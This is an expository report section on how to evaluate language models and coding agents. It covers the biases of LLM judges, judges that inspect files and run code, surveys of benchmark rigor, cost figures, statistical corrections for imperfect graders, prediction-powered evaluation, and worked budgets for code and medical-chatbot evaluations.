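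A judge may not apply the guidelines it is given, even when they are detailed. For *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) wrote nine criteria for answers to scientific questions, with instructions for each mark from 1 to 5, and then deliberately damaged some answers. For example, they added a sentence about an Olympic basketball final to a summary of research on nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean. The four open models they used as judges, all from 2024, were unexpectedly unreliable at grading the damaged answers. The researchers attribute this to "optimism bias", a tendency to be positive instead of critical.

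A judge can also apply a criterion too strictly. Li had four judges grade customer service conversations by two agents, one based on GPT-4o and one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For retail customers, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude on the benchmark's own check, which looks only at whether the database ends up in the right state, but 17.8 points above Claude when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The grading prompt asked whether the agent followed the company's policy, which forbids using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. It may have been right about the policy, but a developer who cared about results and relied on its grades would have picked the worse agent.

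### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

If a model has learned from unreliable web pages that the first medicine is safe from the age of four, a judge trained on the same pages will probably approve its answer. A reference or rubric from a pharmacist gives the judge information that doesn't come from those pages. A reference that the judge writes itself, as in Zheng and colleagues' maths test, helps only with problems the judge can solve.

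Jiang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters for code. They sampled five programs per problem and checked whether a judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 82 per cent of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but only 42 per cent of the time when it had written them itself. Blindness to its own mistakes can't explain most of this drop, because Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell too, from 73 to 44 per cent. A stronger programmer's mistakes are apparently harder for any judge to find. Gemini did lose its lead over Claude 4 Sonnet when judging its own programs, as it would if it tended to miss its own mistakes, but the difference is small.

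Li found the same pattern among the 35 coding agents. On the same tasks, judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than from the weaker half. An evaluator who keeps the same judge while the agents improve should expect it to miss a larger share of their failures. The evaluator can correct for the judge's error rates, but only if those rates are measured on the agent being tested.

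A panel of judges helps only if their errors differ. On the customer service conversations, some judges favoured Claude and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o. Requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation brought the measured difference between the agents within 3 points of the benchmark's. On SWE-bench, all the judges were too lenient towards strong agents, so a majority vote didn't remove the leniency.

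A judge can still be useful when it is weaker than the models it grades. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Choosing at random would have solved 76.1 per cent of the issues, and choosing perfectly would have solved 84.4 per cent. The judge's choices solved 78.2 per cent, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice.

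### Judges that inspect files and run code

A judge that sees only a patch has to guess what the rest of the project does. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two patches that shorten a year to two digits in Django. The first calls `format`, and a judge that assumed this was Python's built-in function concluded that the patches were equivalent. An agent that searched the project found that Django defines its own `format` in that file. Django's function expects a date, but the patch passes it a number, so the patch crashes.

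They then asked judges whether each of 200 patches, half of them correct, would produce the same test results as the reference patch. The judges could see the reference patch, which makes the task easier than Li's.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the issue and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent that explores the project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
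| The same agent, with a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access to the files made little difference to Opus. Most of the gain came from a template that made the agent trace what each test would do with each patch before reaching a verdict. With the template, the agent took about twice as many steps.

These agents could read the project and try out small Python scripts, but they couldn't run the project's code. Some of their remaining errors came from incomplete tracing, and others from guessing what an outside library does from its function names. Running the code would resolve many such cases, and Wang and colleagues' differential testing of SWE-bench patches takes this approach. Similarly, an agent that opens a PDF as an image can see the black squares that spoiled GPT-5's reports, which a judge that reads only the text would miss.

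An agent that runs code has the same limits as a test suite. It needs a working environment for every project, which a model that only reads the code does not, and it can check only the inputs it tries. But a failure it finds is as easy to confirm as a failed test.

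## What do coverage and human judgement cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Stricter tests and careful human grading make a benchmark more accurate, but many benchmark makers do without them. *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and reports that 84.2 per cent didn't consider test coverage, 64.0 per cent relied on a single run, and 82.5 per cent didn't address contamination. For an enlarged set of 672 benchmarks, the figures are 82.5, 66.6 and 79.8 per cent.

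The 84.2 per cent figure for coverage seems to refer only to benchmarks that use tests. If it applied to all 572 benchmarks, about 480 would have ignored coverage, but Cao and colleagues count 224 from 2023 to 2025 and apparently only a few dozen from earlier years. They also treated a precaution as missing if the paper didn't mention it, so some benchmark makers may have done more than they reported.

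Lack of time is part of the explanation. Cao and colleagues also questioned 49 researchers, who often knew that they should clean their data and repeat their experiments but hadn't managed to. Others didn't see the need. More than 40 per cent thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment.

Of the 445 language model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3 per cent, all the tasks came from whatever datasets were readily available.

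Text generation researchers still rely heavily on word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 95 per cent of the papers used an automatic metric. BLEU appeared in 81.5 per cent of translation papers, 2.63 times its rate in other papers (which implies about 31 per cent). It was also the most common metric for dialogue, although Liu and colleagues had shown in 2016 that it works badly there.

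By 2025, 46 per cent of these papers used a model judge and 43 per cent used human evaluation, down from 51. Only 37 per cent of the papers with a judge compared its verdicts with people's. But papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, so judges haven't simply replaced people.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found a similar decline in human evaluation among papers on generating longer texts, excluding translation and code. By their count, 61 per cent of these papers included human evaluation in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation still rose from 446 to 872, but the total number of papers grew faster. Very few researchers calculated in advance how many ratings they needed.

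### What each kind of evidence costs

The table collects cost figures from work described in earlier sections. Few researchers publish prices, so most of the figures are amounts of work.

| Work | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score an output by word overlap | Almost no work once a reference exists | Papineni and colleagues |
| Compare two outputs with a cheap model judge | About 0.1 US cent | Soumik |
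| Find a usable task in existing projects (SWE-bench) | About 39 pull requests collected per task kept | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Enlarge a test suite (HumanEval) | About 80 times as many tests to run | EvalPlus project |
| Run a minimal suite that catches every known wrong program | Usually fewer than 20 tests per contest problem | Luo and colleagues |
| Screen tasks for unfair tests (SWE-bench Verified) | 5,097 expert reviews, about 10 per task kept | OpenAI |
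| Write a task and its grading criteria (FrontierCode) | More than 40 expert hours | Lu and colleagues |
| Grade a freelance project (Remote Labor Index) | About 34 minutes (three graders, 11.4 minutes each) | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Grade a professional task (GDPval) | 109 expert minutes | Patwardhan and colleagues |

If an expert charges $60 an hour, grading one GDPval task costs $109, enough for about 109,000 of the judge's comparisons. The SWE-bench Verified figure is based on three developers reviewing each of 1,699 problems to obtain 500 tasks. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total, which is at least three years of full-time work for one person.

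Running tests is usually cheap, but someone first has to make the project run. Jiang and colleagues call this the most labour-intensive step in building a benchmark from real issues, because each project needs its own combination of software. Newer benchmarks use agents for this step, which replaces people's time with computing time. For SWE-bench-Live, for example, an agent reads the project's documentation, tries the installation commands and corrects the ones that fail.

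Enlarging a test suite also mainly takes more computing time. An 80-fold increase would raise HumanEval from 7.7 tests per problem to about 600. If results from contest problems carry over, 20 well-chosen tests per problem could catch nearly as many mistakes and run about 30 times faster, but selecting them is worthwhile only if people will use the benchmark often.

Improved tests also help evaluate every later model, but extending METR's study of maintainers' decisions to a sixth model requires paying for new reviews.

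### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

An evaluator who can't afford perfect tests can measure how often the existing tests are wrong and adjust the average score accordingly. The adjustment requires the tests' sensitivity, which is the share of correct outputs they accept, and their specificity, which is the share of wrong outputs they reject.

Let p be the true share of correct outputs and q the share that the grader accepts. The accepted outputs consist of correct ones that the grader recognises and wrong ones that it misses:

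$$q = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a model's programs pass 60 per cent of the time, and the tests accept 95 per cent of correct programs and reject 85 per cent of wrong ones. Then the share of programs that are actually correct is p = 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56, so the raw pass rate is almost 4 percentage points too high. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Gao and colleagues cite three recent papers that apply it to evaluation.

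The correction applies only to the average and can't identify which of the programs that passed are wrong. It also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about p.

People have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity because the estimates require a better standard than the grader. To measure specificity, somebody must find the wrong programs that the tests accepted, which the test results can't identify. A second automatic grader may accept the same wrong programs, and its agreement with the tests would then look like evidence that those programs are correct. Checking that the reference solution passes doesn't establish sensitivity, because other correct solutions may fail.

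The rates should also come from outputs of the model under evaluation, as Li's comparison of strong and weak coding agents showed. If specificity in the example were 0.70 instead of 0.85, the same 60 per cent pass rate would imply that only 46 per cent of the programs were correct.

Correcting the pass rate removes a known bias, but estimating the rates used in the correction adds uncertainty. If the 60 per cent comes from 500 programs and experts estimate each rate from 100 programs, the margin of error (half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval) grows from about 4 points for the raw pass rate to about 7 points for the corrected one.

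### Combining a few human labels with many automatic scores

Prediction-powered evaluation extends this idea to graders that return numbers. Gao and colleagues use it to compare two systems. An automatic metric scores both systems' outputs for every question, people label a random sample, and the labelled sample shows how far off the metric's comparison is.

Suppose two chatbots answer thousands of questions about medicines, and pharmacists grade both answers to 200 of them. On those 200, chatbot A leads by an average of 3 points in the pharmacists' grades and 7 in the metric's scores, so the metric overstates A's lead by 4 points. On the remaining questions, A leads by 8 points in the metric's scores, and subtracting the 4-point bias gives an estimated lead of 4.

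The general formula includes a weight λ, which determines how much the metric counts:

$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda \bar{F}_U + \left(\bar{Y}_L - \lambda \bar{F}_L\right)$$

Here Y̅<sub>L</sub> is the average human score difference on the labelled questions, and F̅<sub>L</sub> and F̅<sub>U</sub> are the metric's average differences on the labelled and unlabelled questions. With λ = 1 the estimate is 8 + (3 − 7) = 4, as above. With λ = 0.5 it is 4 + (3 − 3.5) = 3.5, and with λ = 0 it is 3, the average difference in the pharmacists' scores.

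For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average. The labelled questions are a random sample, so the metric has the same expected difference on them as on the others, and the two metric terms, including any bias in the metric, cancel on average. This fails if the pharmacists choose which questions to grade, for example by taking the shortest.

The weight λ that gives the most precise estimate is close to 0 if the metric's score differences are unrelated to people's, and negative if they tend to go the opposite way. With the best weight, the method is never less precise than using the human labels alone, but in practice evaluators have to estimate that weight from the same limited labels.

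### How many labels does a metric save?

Let L be the number of labelled questions, U the number of unlabelled ones, and ρ the correlation between the human and metric score differences. Compared with a study that uses only human labels and is equally precise, the share of labels saved is

$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2$$

The saving is about ρ² when nearly all the questions are unlabelled. If people label half of them, the saving is half as large, because the metric has fewer unlabelled questions to score.

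Gao and colleagues calculated ρ² for every pair of 14 English-to-German systems at WMT22, the 2022 round of the translation competition. The table gives the averages. A label here covers both systems' translations of one text.

| Metric | Correlation with people across whole systems | Labels saved | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.69 | 1.3% | 987 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 3.3% | 967 |
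| COMET-22 | 0.92 | 14.0% | 860 |
| MetricX | 0.95 | 15.5% | 845 |

For English to Russian, the savings were 1.4, 2.5, 10.2 and 13.5 per cent. Metrics trained on human ratings save more labels than BLEU and BERTScore, but even with the best one, people still have to provide most of the labels.

The first two columns of numbers differ so much because averaging over a whole test set cancels much of a metric's random error. The saving in labels depends on how well the metric predicts differences between two translations of the same text, where errors don't average out. The share of labels saved is the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 saves 16 per cent, and saving half requires about 0.71.

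Having people grade both systems on the same texts is simpler and can save more labels, because differences in difficulty between the texts cancel out. Gao and colleagues calculated that grading each system on different texts would increase the variance of the human-only comparison by 128 per cent on average for English to German. The evaluator would then need about 2,280 labels instead of 1,000 for the same precision. The increase was only 16 per cent for English to Chinese in 2023, but the variance rose in all six datasets.

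Results obtained without any human labels look precise but may be wrong. Gao and colleagues built 95 per cent confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, over many random samples of translations. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30 per cent of them contained the true difference in human scores. When the researchers combined GEMBA's scores with human labels, close to 95 per cent of the intervals contained the true difference, and they were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

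Very small labelled samples remain risky. In simulations with 20 labels and no real difference between the systems, the standard version of the test gave false positives in up to 12.3 per cent of trials instead of the intended 5 per cent. With so few labels, the estimates of the variances and λ are unreliable. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the score differences to see how large a lead would arise by chance alone, kept the false positive rate close to 5 per cent.

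All the real data in this study are translations, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks need testing. The method should work wherever people and a metric both score individual outputs, but the savings could be quite different. For a rough indication, Yang and colleagues report a median correlation of about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence in studies that compared model judges with people. If score differences also had a correlation of 0.4, a judge would save about 16 per cent of the labels, roughly as much as MetricX did for German.

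### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

A better judge would reduce the need for human labels further. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than about half, however well the evaluator corrects the judge's bias.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 900 right, and accepts the model's answer only when the two agree. In the best case, the two never make a mistake on the same question. The judge then accepts 800 answers, all correct, and rejects 200. The model was wrong on 100 of those and the judge on the other 100, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the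 truth is 0.44, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most 44 per cent.

If the judge shares half of the model's mistakes, it accepts 50 wrong answers along with 850 correct ones, and the saving falls to about 20 per cent. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it accepts every answer and there is no saving.

The limit matters most when evaluating the strongest models, since no better judge is available for them. It doesn't apply if the judge has information that makes it more accurate than the model, such as a pharmacist's reference or the result of running a program.

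### One grader or three?

Dividing a budget also means choosing between more questions and more grades per question. Suppose the evaluator can pay for N gradings in total and has k people grade each question. Let σ<sub>q</sub> be the standard deviation of the true score differences between questions and σ<sub>r</sub> that of the graders' random errors. The variance of the overall average is then

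$$\frac{k\,\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2}{N}$$

The margin of error is smallest with one grader per question (k = 1). With 800 gradings, σ<sub>q</sub> = 24 points and σ<sub>r</sub> = 18 points, it is about 2.1 points. With three graders per question, it rises to 3.1 points because the same 800 gradings cover only a third as many questions.

One grader per question is therefore usually best for comparing averages, but some questions still need a second grader to measure how much graders agree. An evaluator who needs a reliable verdict on each output, as in the Remote Labor Index, has good reason to pay for three graders per output.

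The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a model. When a new task takes 40 expert hours and another run takes a few minutes of computing time, repeating the run is an inexpensive way to reduce random error, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, advise researchers to justify the number of runs, for example by adding runs until the average stabilizes.

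### A budget for a code task

Suppose a team has 200 hours of programmers' time to evaluate a coding agent on 500 recent issues that already have working environments and developer-written tests. Writing new tasks to FrontierCode's standard is impractical, since 200 hours is enough for fewer than five. The times below are assumptions, and a real team should replace them with its own.

| Work | Hours |
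|---|---|
| Set up the full test suite of every project and run it on all patches | 10 |
| Check 115 issues whose tests may be too strict, at 20 minutes each | 38 |
| Check 120 generated tests that reject previously accepted patches, at 20 minutes each | 40 |
| Review 200 of the agent's patches, at 30 minutes each | 100 |
| Have a second programmer review 24 of them | 12 |

The first step goes before the others because it needs little human time, and Wang and colleagues found that it exposed 7.8 per cent of accepted patches as faulty. The 115 issues are 23 per cent of the total, which matches the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged. People need to check the generated tests because some will depend on details of the reference patch, as Yu and colleagues found. The patch reviews come last so that they measure the errors of the final tests.

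Suppose 300 patches pass the improved tests and 200 fail. The programmers review a random 130 of the passes and 70 of the failures, without knowing which is which. They find that 14 of the passes are wrong and 5 of the failures are correct. The corrected success rate is

$$0.60 \times \frac{116}{130} + 0.40 \times \frac{5}{70} \approx 0.56$$

This version of the correction needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because the team samples directly from the passes and the failures.

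The margin of error is about 5 points, allowing for the limited number of both issues and reviews. Reviewing 200 random patches without using the tests would give a margin of about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 330 reviews. In this example, the tests reduce the number of reviews needed by about 40 per cent, although people still review two-fifths of the patches. Tests this accurate predict the programmers' verdicts far better than MetricX predicts differences between translations.

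Even so, improving the tests takes more time than it saves when a team evaluates only one agent. The 330 reviews would take about 166 hours, while the test work and the 200 reviews take 188, not counting the second reviews. With two or more agents, improving the tests saves time overall, because the 88 hours spent on them don't recur. Evaluating five agents would take 588 hours with the improved tests and 830 without them. A team that expects to evaluate only one agent should put nearly all its time into reviewing patches.

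### A budget for an open-ended task

Suppose a hospital has collected 10,000 questions from parents and has 200 hours of pharmacists' time to choose between two chatbots. A pharmacist needs 12 minutes to grade both chatbots' answers to one question on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write the instructions, practise on sample answers and settle disagreements | 20 |
| Grade both answers to 800 random questions | 160 |
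| Have a second pharmacist grade 100 of these questions | 20 |

A model judge compares the answers to all 10,000 questions, in both orders to reduce position bias. At Soumik's price of about a tenth of a cent per comparison, the 20,000 comparisons cost about $20. The judge's verdicts don't need to be on the pharmacists' scale, because λ converts one to the other.

If the score differences vary between questions and graders as much as in the earlier example, 800 labels alone give a margin of error of 2.1 points. How much the judge reduces that margin depends on how well its verdicts correlate with the pharmacists' score differences.

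| Correlation | Margin of error | Labels needed for this margin without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 points | 807 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 points | 938 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 points | 1,457 |

With a correlation of 0.4, using the judge is equivalent to collecting 138 extra labels, which would have taken the pharmacists about 28 hours. That is good value for $20, but it improves the margin by only 0.2 points. The hospital can calculate the correlation after the first 100 questions and then decide whether to look for a better judge.

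Giving the judge a rubric for each question might raise the correlation, but writing a rubric may take a pharmacist longer than grading two answers. As with the improved tests, the hospital would make up that time only by using the rubrics for many chatbots.

The average can also hide rare but dangerous answers. If one answer in 200 recommends a harmful dose, the 800 graded questions will include only about four such answers from each chatbot. The pharmacists could spend some of the time set aside for second grading on answers that the judge flags as dangerous. They should keep these answers separate from the random sample, because including them would bias the average.

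Before spending any of this, the hospital should decide how large a difference would change its choice. If it only needs to know the difference to within 4 points, about 216 labelled questions are enough even without the judge, and grading them takes about 43 hours instead of 160.
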